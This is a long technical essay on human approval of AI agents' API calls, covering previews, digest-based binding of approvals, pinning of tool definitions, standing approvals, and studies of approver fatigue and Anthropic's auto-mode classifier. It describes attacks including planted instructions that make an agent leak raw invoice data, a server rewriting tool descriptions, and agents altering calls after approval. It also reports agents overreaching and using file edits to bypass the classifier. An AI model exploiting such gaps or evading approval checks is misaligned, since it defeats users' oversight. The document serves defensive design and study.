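A *preview* reads the current data and compares it with the request. For `update_contact`, the gateway would send a GET to contact 4812's URL and find which fields the PUT omits. Even looking up the contact's name is useful, because an approver who expects to change Ana Silva's phone number can then notice that contact 4812 is somebody else.

PromptQL's *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI agents for business data, recommends showing the target, its current state, the exact change and the reason.

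A preview needs permission to read the record, adds a request before every prompt, and shows the approver data they might not otherwise see. It can also be wrong about what the service will do. If the developers built PUT as a partial update, fields left out of the request will keep their values, even though the card warns that they will be lost.

A *dry run* can avoid that mistake. Some APIs let a client send the real request with an option that makes the service check it and report the result without saving anything. The service applies its own rules, so the report should show whether the name and postal address would be kept. The report may still omit later effects, such as an email that a separate program sends after the change.

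A gateway should request a dry run only if the API documents the option. An API that doesn't support the option might ignore it and carry out the change, so an attempt to preview a deletion could delete the record before anyone had approved it.

If the gateway can't run a preview, it should keep the "Erases" line on the card and write "Not checked" beside it, because the person approving the call could take a missing line to mean that nothing will be erased. The record may also change between the preview and the approval, so the gateway may need to compare it again before sending the request.

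### Approval inside generated code

When an agent writes a program that makes many API requests, no card can list them all in advance. A developer can instead have the program stop at each consequential request.

Cloudflare's Code Mode toolkit supports this through *connectors*, which stand between the agent's program and outside services. *Use an OpenAPI service with Code Mode* describes one type of connector that turns each operation in an OpenAPI specification into a function the program can call. The agent's developer decides which functions need approval and marks them with `requiresApproval: true`. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* contrasts this with elicitation, where the developer of the MCP server decides when to ask.

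The program from earlier that deletes inactive contacts could look like this with an invented connector called `contacts`:

```js
async () => {
  const old = await contacts.listContacts({ active: false });
  for (const c of old.items) {
    await contacts.deleteContact({ contactId: c.id });
  }
}
```

Suppose that the developer has marked `deleteContact` but not `listContacts`. The program fetches the list without asking anyone. When it reaches the first deletion, Cloudflare's runtime, the software that supervises the program, records the call as pending and stops the program before the deletion happens. The user's screen can then show something like this:

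```json
{ "connector": "contacts",
  "method": "deleteContact",
  "args": { "contactId": 4812 } }
```

If the user approves, the runtime restarts the same program from the beginning. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* explains that the runtime gives the program the recorded results of calls that have already finished instead of repeating those calls. The program therefore gets the same list of contacts, the runtime carries out the approved deletion, and the program continues to the next one.

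The approver now sees which contact the program will delete, something not yet determined when the agent wrote the code. This is much better than approving the outer tool.

In the pending call, `method` is the name of the connector's function, and the HTTP method isn't recorded. A pending `updateContact` would therefore show the contact's number and the new phone number but not PUT, just like an ordinary MCP prompt. However, the connector runs in the developer's own application. In a Cloudflare example that requires approval for `create_order`, the same file contains the API's address and the code that makes the request, so a developer could add the method and full address to the screen.

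A more general function can reveal more of the request. According to SecureAuth, which documents a gateway for agents, the function that programs use inside Cloudflare's own `execute` tool takes inputs that include the HTTP method, path, query and body. An approval step at that function could show all four without extra work, although Cloudflare's ready-made server doesn't include such a step.

If the user had to approve each inner call, 200 inactive contacts would mean 200 prompts, none of which would show the total. If the API allows it, the developer could add a function that accepts a list of contacts and requires a single approval. The card could then show the number of contacts and their names.

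Refusing a call partway through a program doesn't undo the calls before it. If a user approves ten contact deletions and refuses the eleventh, the program ends with ten contacts deleted. Cloudflare's toolkit has a separate rollback feature, but it can reverse a call only if the connector's developer has written code for that. The card for an inner call should therefore also list what the program has already changed. Code Mode is experimental, and Cloudflare warns that its behaviour may change.

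### Plain words and the literal request

Someone who manages customer accounts may never have heard of PUT, so showing a method and a path could make the rest of the prompt harder to read. PromptQL's product shows the person who asked for the action a plain-language summary and records the endpoint and method of each outgoing call in an audit log. The log helps someone investigate a mistake later, but it doesn't help the approver prevent it.

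The first two lines of the card for `update_contact` state the effect in ordinary language, so someone who doesn't know HTTP can decide whether to approve the call. The literal request is underneath for anyone who wants to check it.

A plain summary alone can be wrong without anyone noticing. If a developer wrote "Update this customer's details?" in advance, the person would see the same question whether the call corrected one digit or erased the record. A summary written by the agent, such as "I'll update Ana's phone number", would be sincere but leave out part of what the call does.

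Showing only the literal request leaves the reader to work out what it will do. A programmer may recognise the danger in a PUT with a single field, but someone without that training may see only a familiar phone number and approve it.

Showing the headline and the request together lets a reader compare them. Someone who knows the API would notice a problem if a headline about a new phone number appeared above a PUT with a one-field body. An approver who doesn't know the API can send the card to a colleague who does.

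The program that draws the card should write the headline from a fixed template, using values from the request and the preview. The HTTP method is a useful starting point for the template, but it isn't enough, because a POST that charges a credit card could get the headline "Create a record". For operations that spend money, send messages or destroy data, someone who knows the service needs to write the template by hand.

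PromptQL's guide also recommends sending each request to the person responsible for the outcome. For contact 4812, that might be the account manager, who would be more likely than an engineer to spot the wrong customer. But an engineer would be more likely to notice that the request was going to the live system instead of the test one.

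## Making sure the approved request is the one that runs

A card that describes a request correctly when the user reads it can be out of date a minute later. In *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who confirms her identity with a face scan and approves an order for replacement machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, increases the quantity and changes the shipping destination. If the software recorded only that she said yes, the new order could go through under her approval.

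With a generated tool, the API request can change even if the agent's call stays the same. The server looks up the method and address by the tool's name, and these may have changed by the time it runs the call.

*Binding* means tying an approval to one exact request, so that no other request can run under it. In an October 2026 audit of ten agent runtimes (the software that runs agents), Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding in eight cases. In four of them, what ran could differ from what the user had approved.

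### Binding, step by step

Two programs may write the same JSON request with fields in a different order or with different spacing, so a plain text comparison would find differences that don't matter. Binding therefore starts with a *canonical form*, a single agreed way of writing the data.

*RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines such a form, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS). JCS removes the spaces between items, sorts the field names at every level, keeps lists in their original order, and writes each number in one fixed way. The document is informational and not an official internet standard, but ASU, the prototype gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues, uses JCS.

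The gateway then computes a *digest* of the canonical text with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a code of 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one character of the text produces an unrelated code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. If *r* is the record of the request, its digest *h* is:

```text
h = SHA-256( JCS( r ) )
```

The whole procedure, based on ASU's, has six steps:

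1. The gateway builds the record of the request and puts it in canonical form.
2. It computes the digest.
3. It stores the record and the digest with a one-time number and an expiry time, and gives the agent only a reference number.
4. The user reads the card and approves it.
5. When the agent comes back with the reference number, the gateway checks that the approval is unused and hasn't expired, marks it as used, and runs the stored request.
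6. If the agent sends the call again with different contents, the digests don't match and the gateway refuses to run anything.

In step 4, the user's phone signs the approval with a passkey, a secret key that stays on the phone. The signature covers this value:

```text
c = SHA-256( JCS( { tag, digest: h, approval_id, nonce, grant_digest } ) )
```

Here `tag` is a fixed label, `approval_id` is the reference number and `nonce` is the one-time number. The last field is empty unless the user also grants a standing approval. The agent can set a `confirm` flag itself, but it can't produce this signature.

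Kodathala and colleagues simulated attacks in which the agent changed the arguments after approval, reused an old approval, applied a permission to a new recipient, or swapped the file behind an approved link. All four attacks always succeeded when the approval covered only the session, and never succeeded against ASU. The researchers expected this, since an approval that isn't tied to a specific action can always be used for a different one.

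Two features of JCS could cause trouble with API requests. It treats numbers as ordinary JavaScript numbers, which are exact only up to about nine quadrillion. A program could round the contact numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 to the same value, and requests about two different customers would then have the same digest. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text. JCS also leaves text unchanged, so an "é" stored as one character and an "é" stored as a letter plus an accent look the same on the card but have different digests. This mismatch is less serious because it only causes a needless refusal.

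### Retries, expiry and changed circumstances

Single-use approvals create a problem when a reply gets lost. The gateway may have run the request and marked the approval as used, but the agent didn't receive the result, so it tries again. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a solution for a company assistant that files access requests. If the assistant repeats an identical submission, the system returns the original tracking number instead of filing a second request. If the assistant asks for a different dashboard or level of access, the employee has to confirm again.

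This works when the gateway can determine what happened. If the API's reply to the gateway is lost, the service may or may not have carried out the request. Repeating a PUT is usually safe, but for a POST that places an order, it would be better to check the order list or ask the user.

An expiry time limits how much can change before the request runs. Tsipursky argues that a narrow permission lasting five minutes is easier to audit than one lasting all afternoon. The approver's authority may change even within five minutes. In Biometric Update's example, the system checks just before granting access that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard.

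The record at the service can change too. If a colleague fills in two more fields before the user approves, the stored request still matches the card but will erase more than the card lists. Some APIs support conditional requests, which prevent this. The gateway attaches the version label it received when it read the record, and the service refuses the change if the record has been edited since.

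If the user corrects a value on the card, the gateway should treat the result as a new request. It would compute a new digest and show the card again, because the correction could affect other lines, such as the list of recipients.

### PUT against PATCH

Suppose that the contact service offers both methods, and the user approves a PATCH that changes one phone number. Afterwards, a PUT arrives with the same address and body. In canonical form, the two requests are:

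```text
{"address":"https://api.example.com/v2/contacts/4812","body":{"phone":"555-0142"},"method":"PATCH"}

{"address":"https://api.example.com/v2/contacts/4812","body":{"phone":"555-0142"},"method":"PUT"}
```

The texts differ in one word, so their digests are different:

```text
SHA-256( first text )  ≠  SHA-256( second text )
```

The approval contains the digest of the PATCH. The gateway refuses the PUT, which would have erased the rest of the record.

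Now suppose that the gateway computes the digest from the tool call instead. Both requests come from the same call, which has only one canonical form:

```text
{"arguments":{"contactId":4812,"phone":"555-0142"},"tool":"update_contact"}
```

This example is inferred from the definition of the digest, not from a test. At 10:00, the server's mapping turns `update_contact` into a PATCH, and the user approves the call. At 10:02, an administrator reloads the API specification, in which the provider has moved the label `updateContact` from the PATCH entry to the PUT entry. At 10:03, the gateway runs the approved call. The tool's name and arguments are unchanged, so the digest still matches, and the server sends a PUT. Storing the call doesn't help, because the server applies the new mapping to the stored call.

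A digest of the tool's name and arguments therefore fixes the endpoint only if the mapping can't change. For a generated tool, the record should contain the finished request and a few facts about where it came from:

| Part of the record | What could change without a new approval if it were missing |
|---|---|
| HTTP method | A partial update could become a replacement |
| Full address, with the query string | The call could go to the live system instead of the test system |
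| Body | The service could receive a different phone number |
| Account whose credentials the gateway adds | The call could change contact 4812 in another company's data |
| Version of the tool definition and its mapping | The card could rely on a description or default that no longer applies |

The version matters even when the record contains the whole request, because the same request can have a different effect under a new version of the API. If a call leaves out `notify` and the provider changes the default from false to true, an identical request will now email the customer. A gateway that compares versions would detect the new specification and prompt for approval again, but no digest can reveal a change that the provider makes without updating the specification.

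ASU's record has no separate fields for the HTTP method or endpoint, so a developer adapting the design to generated tools would need to add them. ASU also drops the query string from any web address in the arguments. That rule would be wrong for the request's own address, whose query string may contain `notify=false`.

A service can also respond with a redirect, an instruction to send the request to another address. Many HTTP libraries follow redirects automatically. A gateway that binds approvals should stop and treat the redirected request as a new one.

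### When a tool's definition changes

The tool's definition can also change long after the user installs the server. Totten (2026), in *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You*, points out that the operator of a remote server can rewrite a tool's description at any time, and the new text reaches the model without a new approval prompt. In his example, a user checks and approves a server's tools. A week later, one tool's description includes an instruction to copy an attacker on every email. The change can affect the agent's behaviour before the agent calls that tool, because the model reads all the descriptions when the host application loads the list.

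A user has more control over a server that runs on their own machine, because they can keep a fixed version and the definitions change only when they install an update. They lose this advantage if the server updates automatically.

The defence is *pinning*. When the user approves a tool, the host application or gateway saves a digest of the tool's name, description, inputs and annotations. Each time the server sends its list of tools, the host or gateway recomputes the digests. If one has changed, it blocks the tool, shows the user the difference and asks for approval again. Totten, who works for the API gateway company Zuplo, considers pinning the right approach, but in June 2026 Zuplo's gateway didn't yet do it automatically. It let administrators publish a chosen subset of tools and kept a log of every call. The log can help someone investigate a harmful change but won't stop it.

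Most changes are probably innocent, such as a corrected spelling mistake or a new optional input, and asking the person to approve every one adds prompts. But the program can't safely ignore changes in wording, because they could include a harmful instruction to the model. Showing only the changed words would at least make each prompt quick to read.

The host application can pin a generated tool's definition, but not its method and address, which stay on the server. `update_contact` could therefore switch from PATCH to PUT while its visible definition stays the same. An upgrade to the converter could also change how it builds the request, as with FastMCP's handling of empty values. The server or gateway that holds the mapping from tool to request has to pin that mapping together with the definition.

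A company that runs its own gateway can do this, but a user of someone else's remote server can't, because only the server's operator can see the mapping. The server could publish a version number for the mapping, but the user would have to trust the operator to change the number when the mapping changed.

### Standing approvals

A *standing approval*, such as "always allow", lets the agent make later calls without asking the person again. If the host application stores this approval under the tool's name alone, the approval covers any arguments the agent chooses and every later version of the tool. It might also cover a tool with the same name on a different server.

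A user can approve future requests by binding the approval to a set of limits, since the digest of a request can't be approved before the request exists. ASU offers this when a user ticks "allow similar" on a card. The gateway builds the permission from the call the user has just approved and includes the permission's digest in what the phone signs. Amounts can vary up to a cap, and free text can vary up to a set length. Every other argument must keep its approved value, including all recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses. The permission applies to one tool in one session, and it has an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a limit on the total amount.

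Suppose that a user approves a change to Ana Silva's phone number and expects a few corrections. A narrow permission could allow PATCH requests to contact 4812 that change only the phone number, at most three times in the next hour, under the current tool definition. The table compares it with "always allow" stored under the tool's name:

| Later call to `update_contact` | "Always allow" | Narrow permission |
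|---|---|---|
| Corrects Ana's phone number ten minutes later | Runs | Runs |
| Changes Ana's email address | Runs | Asks |
| Changes another customer's phone number | Runs | Asks |
| Sends a PUT with only the phone number | Runs | Asks |
| Corrects Ana's phone number the next day | Runs | Asks |

If the API supported only PUT, the permission would also have to require the body to include every other field with its current value. Otherwise, the agent could stay within the limits and still erase most of the record by leaving fields out.

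Separate small actions can add up to a large one, so Kodathala and colleagues also count actions across permissions. ASU's default settings trigger a new prompt after five non-read actions, or 200 dollars in total, within ten minutes. No standing approval can satisfy this prompt.

Even narrow permissions can be risky. In one of the simulations, the agent tried to extend a permission to a new recipient. Offering "allow similar" reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to 0% for a simulated approver who sometimes overlooks details. It raised the rate from 30% to 70% for one who often approves without reading, because one careless approval also covered later calls. The researchers chose how often each simulated approver makes mistakes, so these figures show how a permission can help or harm, but not how often the attack would succeed against real people.

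### Payments and OAuth

Banks had to solve a similar problem for online payments. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017), the code that authorises a remote payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and the payer must be made aware of both. Changing either invalidates the code, and the payment provider may accept the code only once.

When payments are approved as a batch, the regulation requires the code to be specific to the total amount and the listed payees. A gateway could likewise bind a single approval for deleting 200 inactive contacts to the complete list of those contacts.

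Several of the regulation's exemptions resemble narrow standing approvals. A customer can go through the full check once to add someone to a list of trusted payees, and the provider may then skip it for payments to that person. The provider may also skip the check for later payments in a series with the same amount and payee. It may do the same for remote payments of up to €30 each, as long as either the total since the last check stays within €100 or the number of payments since then stays within five. These exemptions restrict the payee, the amount or the number of payments, whereas "always allow" for a tool name restricts none of them.

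The amount and payee cover most of what matters about a payment. For `update_contact`, what matters includes the customer, the method and the fields the call will erase, so a general system needs a more flexible record.

OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to a user's account, has such a record. Ordinary OAuth permissions are broad, such as access to read a profile. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, add *Rich Authorization Requests*, in which a program states in JSON what it wants to do. Their example is a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant's account. An invented request for the contact service could look like this:

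```json
{ "type": "contact_change",
  "actions": ["replace"],
  "locations": ["https://api.example.com/v2/contacts"],
  "identifier": "4812" }
```

The authorisation server, which manages access to the account, prompts the user to consent to these details. If the user agrees, the server makes the details available to the API, which enforces them. An agent with this permission couldn't use it to replace contact 977, even if it bypassed the gateway. However, the API's provider has to define the `contact_change` type and build the check. A gateway can tie approvals to requests even when the API has no support for approvals.

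The standard leaves the display of the details up to each deployment, and one could reduce the JSON above to "Manage your contacts" when showing it to the user. The request may also travel through the user's browser, so Lodderstedt and colleagues require programs to protect it against tampering if its integrity matters. The sample access token in the standard is valid for an hour, and the API would have to prevent the agent from making the same payment twice in that time.

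*Backchannel authentication* lets the user approve on a separate device, usually a phone. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a customer who uses a phone to authorise a payment at a shop's terminal. The program can include a short message, such as a random code, that appears on both devices so the customer can check that the request on the phone is for this payment and not someone else's. It can also request an expiry time.

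The specification calls this text a "binding message", but it only links two screens. A matching code on the phone doesn't show the amount or the HTTP method. A developer can combine the two OAuth methods, because backchannel requests can carry the authorization details defined in RFC 9396.

| Precedent | What the approval covers | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| European payment rule | One amount and one payee, or a batch | The amount and the payee |
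| Rich Authorization Requests | The actions, places and other details in the request | Whatever the deployment shows of those details |
| Backchannel authentication | One request for access, with an optional expiry time | A request on a second device, with an optional short message |

### The display must be honest

A signature over a digest doesn't prove what the user saw. When a phone signs with a passkey, it doesn't show the value it is signing. The user sees a card on a web page, and that page also passes the value to the phone. An attacker who controlled the page could show a card for the PATCH and have the phone sign the digest of the PUT. The signature would be valid, the gateway would run the PUT, and the log would record that the user had approved it.

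Kodathala and colleagues state this limit. They checked a mathematical model of ASU with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. When they assumed an honest display, Tamarin proved that an action runs only if the person approved that same action. Without that assumption, it found the attack in which the page shows one card and has the phone sign another.

The European Commission addressed the same weakness by requiring payment providers to protect the information displayed to the payer, as well as the amount and payee. The draft *OAuth Authorization Evidence* (2026) proposes a signed record of what the user saw and how they responded. An investigator could compare that record with the request that ran, but a malicious page could misreport what it had displayed.

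## Whether approvers notice what they are shown

Even an accurate approval card tied to the exact request does no good if the user clicks "Allow" without reading it. The research so far suggests that more detailed prompts help people whose only task is to review requests, but people busy with other work often approve a dangerous command even when the prompt shows it.

### Four prompts for the same request

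*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment comparing four approval prompts with 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one kind of prompt and made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were harmful.

In the researchers' main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. A reviewer can detect the problem only if they know where the file's contents came from.

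The simplest prompt gave a short description of the action. A second version added the exact arguments. A third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done, in order. The last version, a consequence summary, had the same facts as the log but connected the ones that mattered. In the example, the reviewer reads that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer still has to decide whether this breaks the instruction.

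| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log added | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence summary | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

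Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. It is less certain that arranging those facts into a summary helped. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimate that the summary reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the data are consistent with no effect.

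The summary didn't help volunteers reject harmful requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps. They approved 7 of 30 with the log and 7 of 30 with the summary. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

Only 20 people used each prompt, and the researchers didn't register their analysis plan in advance. About half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, a far higher share than most users would see, and this probably kept them alert.

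The summaries they read were also correct, which wouldn't always be true in a real product. In a separate test without people, the software that traces consequences detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it lacked evidence for the other six. Hossain and colleagues warn that people might trust a confident but wrong summary, and call for a study of whether reviewers would catch one.

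### The method and the endpoint

No published experiment appears to vary whether an approval prompt shows the HTTP method and endpoint. In the nearest evidence, changing the prompt from a short description to the exact arguments reduced harmful approvals from 55.0% to 43.3%.

That step is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues give no interval for it, but a calculation from the counts gives a 95% interval from a reduction of about 24 points to an increase of about 1. The calculation treats every decision as independent, but each volunteer made several, so the true interval is probably wider. The evidence is stronger for the combined step from the short description to the full log, which shows a reduction of 22.5 points, with an interval of roughly 10 to 35 by the same method.

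The result about arguments probably applies best to the server's address, because a reviewer can compare an unfamiliar address with the expected one, much as they would check an email's recipient. The result applies less well to the method, because a person has to know what PUT means before seeing it can change their decision.

Whether approvers notice harm also depends on where the evidence is. In the phone-number example, nothing in the arguments of `update_contact` is wrong, so reviewers would need facts from outside the call, as in the `report.csv` case. The results for the log and the summary may therefore be a better guide than the result for the arguments, although neither came from a test of an API request.

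A direct test would be fairly simple. One group could see the tool's name and arguments, a second could see those plus the method and address, and a third could see a headline such as "Erases 3 fields". Most calls would be harmless, as in ordinary use. The participants would include people who don't know HTTP.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic tested approvers in conditions closer to ordinary work. In August 2026, it made *auto mode* the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, on several plans. In this mode, a *classifier* (here, a language model) reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and decides whether to block them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers.

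The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

Testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six it allowed one that the tester had refused.

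People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Some of this decline could have another cause, because testers who approve quickly may also get through more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random.

About 86% of testers approved the dangerous command even though it was on the screen. Displaying the real request therefore doesn't ensure that people notice what it contains, though it gives them a chance to object.

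Every tester saw a command without a plain statement of its effect, so the experiment doesn't show how much the design of the prompt matters. A headline about erased fields might work better. The testers also had none of their own data at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. The company was justifying a change to its own product, and nobody outside it appears to have repeated the study.

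Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. This is weak evidence of carelessness, since an attentive user would approve nearly all prompts if nearly all were harmless. The company points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. That suggests they read plans more closely, but they may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different approach.

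The volunteers in the four-prompt experiment refused 45% of harmful requests even with the shortest prompt, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the requests were different. But the volunteers only had to review requests, whereas the testers were trying to finish a coding task. Most people who use agents are also trying to finish a task while they review requests.

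### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar prompts, most of them harmless. When the answer is almost always "yes", reading each prompt takes time and rarely changes the decision.

The problem is older than AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens that Android phones showed before installing an app. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tend to accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of browser warnings is more encouraging, because it found that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

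Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle requests from coding agents. They interviewed 18 people and then ran a survey, in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions and could choose more than one answer:

| How respondents described their behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
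| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

These are self-reports, and the researchers suspect that the true share who have become less careful is higher. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Knowing about the risks is apparently not enough to make people read approval prompts, though the link may simply reflect heavy users of agents hearing about more incidents.

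*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines a related task, code review, and follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't just become more lenient overall. They may partly have learned that the agents' work was usually good.

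An attacker can also cause fatigue by having a compromised agent send request after request until the user gives in. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this against ASU, their prototype gateway. The attack always succeeded against a simulated approver when the gateway's request limits were off, and 45% to 60% of the time when they were on. Those limits include one waiting card per session, six calls a minute, and a lockout after three refusals. As with their other simulations, the percentages don't predict how real people would respond.

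Designers can respond to fatigue by asking less often, by making each prompt more informative, or by having software make the decision.

### Fewer prompts, chosen by effect

Asking for approval only when a call has serious effects fits how people already divide their attention. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. A host application that skipped prompts for calls that really are read-only would save people's attention for the calls they consider risky.

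This works only if the user can recognise a risky call. Someone who reads only the title could miss the danger in "Update a contact" but would probably notice it in "Replace the whole record". The program that decides when to prompt also needs accurate labels. Until more tools have them, stricter defaults would mean more prompts.

Fatigue explains only part of the problem. In Anthropic's experiment, people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If that result holds elsewhere, showing people fewer prompts won't be enough.

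*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, were *overreach*, meaning that they went beyond the assigned tasks.

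One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided on ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, after a model had allowed the other eight. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of effect: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Who decided | Average prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
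|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model first, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The groups with fewer prompts didn't make better decisions. After adjustment, the group with its own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1 points).

The main reason is that people rarely made a firm rule. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions that came up for approval. All the private-data actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any useful work, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

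Yan's results are also some evidence that clear wording doesn't by itself make people refuse actions they didn't ask for. The prompts described each action plainly, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and put the technical tool name behind a "more-info" icon. People asked to approve each action individually still allowed 40.3% of the overreach.

Some of those approvals may have been sensible. In that group, 30 of 34 people allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, a call they might have wanted. The whole session took about 11 minutes on average, probably too little time for much fatigue, so fewer prompts might help more over a working week than they did here.

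A firm rule can protect someone who isn't paying attention, but a broad "never" also blocks useful work. Narrower rules are a possible compromise. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a 16-person trial of a system called ConLeash. According to Yan, ConLeash reuses an approval only within limits on the tool and its arguments.

### Fuller prompts

The best argument for a fuller prompt is that people can't object to an effect they can't see. The four-prompt experiment suggests people use extra facts when they have time to read them.

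According to Anthropic, permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 100 prompts a day, the median times in the four-prompt experiment would amount to about 27 minutes with short descriptions and 55 minutes with consequence summaries. Volunteers also rated the summaries as more demanding, with a workload score of 43.0, compared with 27.3 for the short descriptions.

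A fuller prompt can also lead people to refuse more harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and people refused requests at the same rates as the volunteers, replacing short descriptions with consequence summaries would stop about 0.3 more harmful requests per 1,000 and about 58 more harmless ones. The real figures would probably be lower, because people who rarely see a harmful request would be less suspicious. Still, the extra refusals are a good reason not to show a full card for every lookup.

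A prompt can be more informative without being much longer. Volunteers decided about five seconds faster with the consequence summary than with the log, although both contained the same facts. For `update_contact`, the headline about the erased fields is probably the most important addition.

This combines well with fewer prompts. If a program asks only about calls that erase data, spend money or contact someone, the user can take half a minute to read each prompt. No experiment has yet tested that combination over weeks of real work, so it's unclear how long people would keep reading.

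### Automated review

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however many prompts came before. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

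Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the agent's actions. Claude Code lets the agent read and edit files inside the project without review, but the classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and calls to external tools. A quick check runs first, and the classifier reasons at length only about actions this check flags. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. This makes it harder for the agent, or text planted in a web page, to persuade the classifier to approve an action.

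If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan. The earlier description of Claude Code as prompting before nearly every destructive call therefore no longer applies by default.

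How well the classifier performs depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | 0.4%, in a separate set of 10,000 real calls |
| Anthropic, the commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Independent stress test, all actions | 81.0% | Not reported |
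| Independent stress test, only actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |

For the stress test in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's goal was clear but the target, scope or level of risk was not. They examined 253 actions that changed something, and more than a third never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. The agents often used such edits to get the same result as a command that the classifier would have reviewed.

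Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the material was so different. Their test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic had strengthened the classifier by August. But their result shows that a classifier can perform well on clearly dangerous commands and badly on requests whose limits the user left vague.

Anthropic acknowledges that in most of the misses it examined, auto mode's classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The company calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

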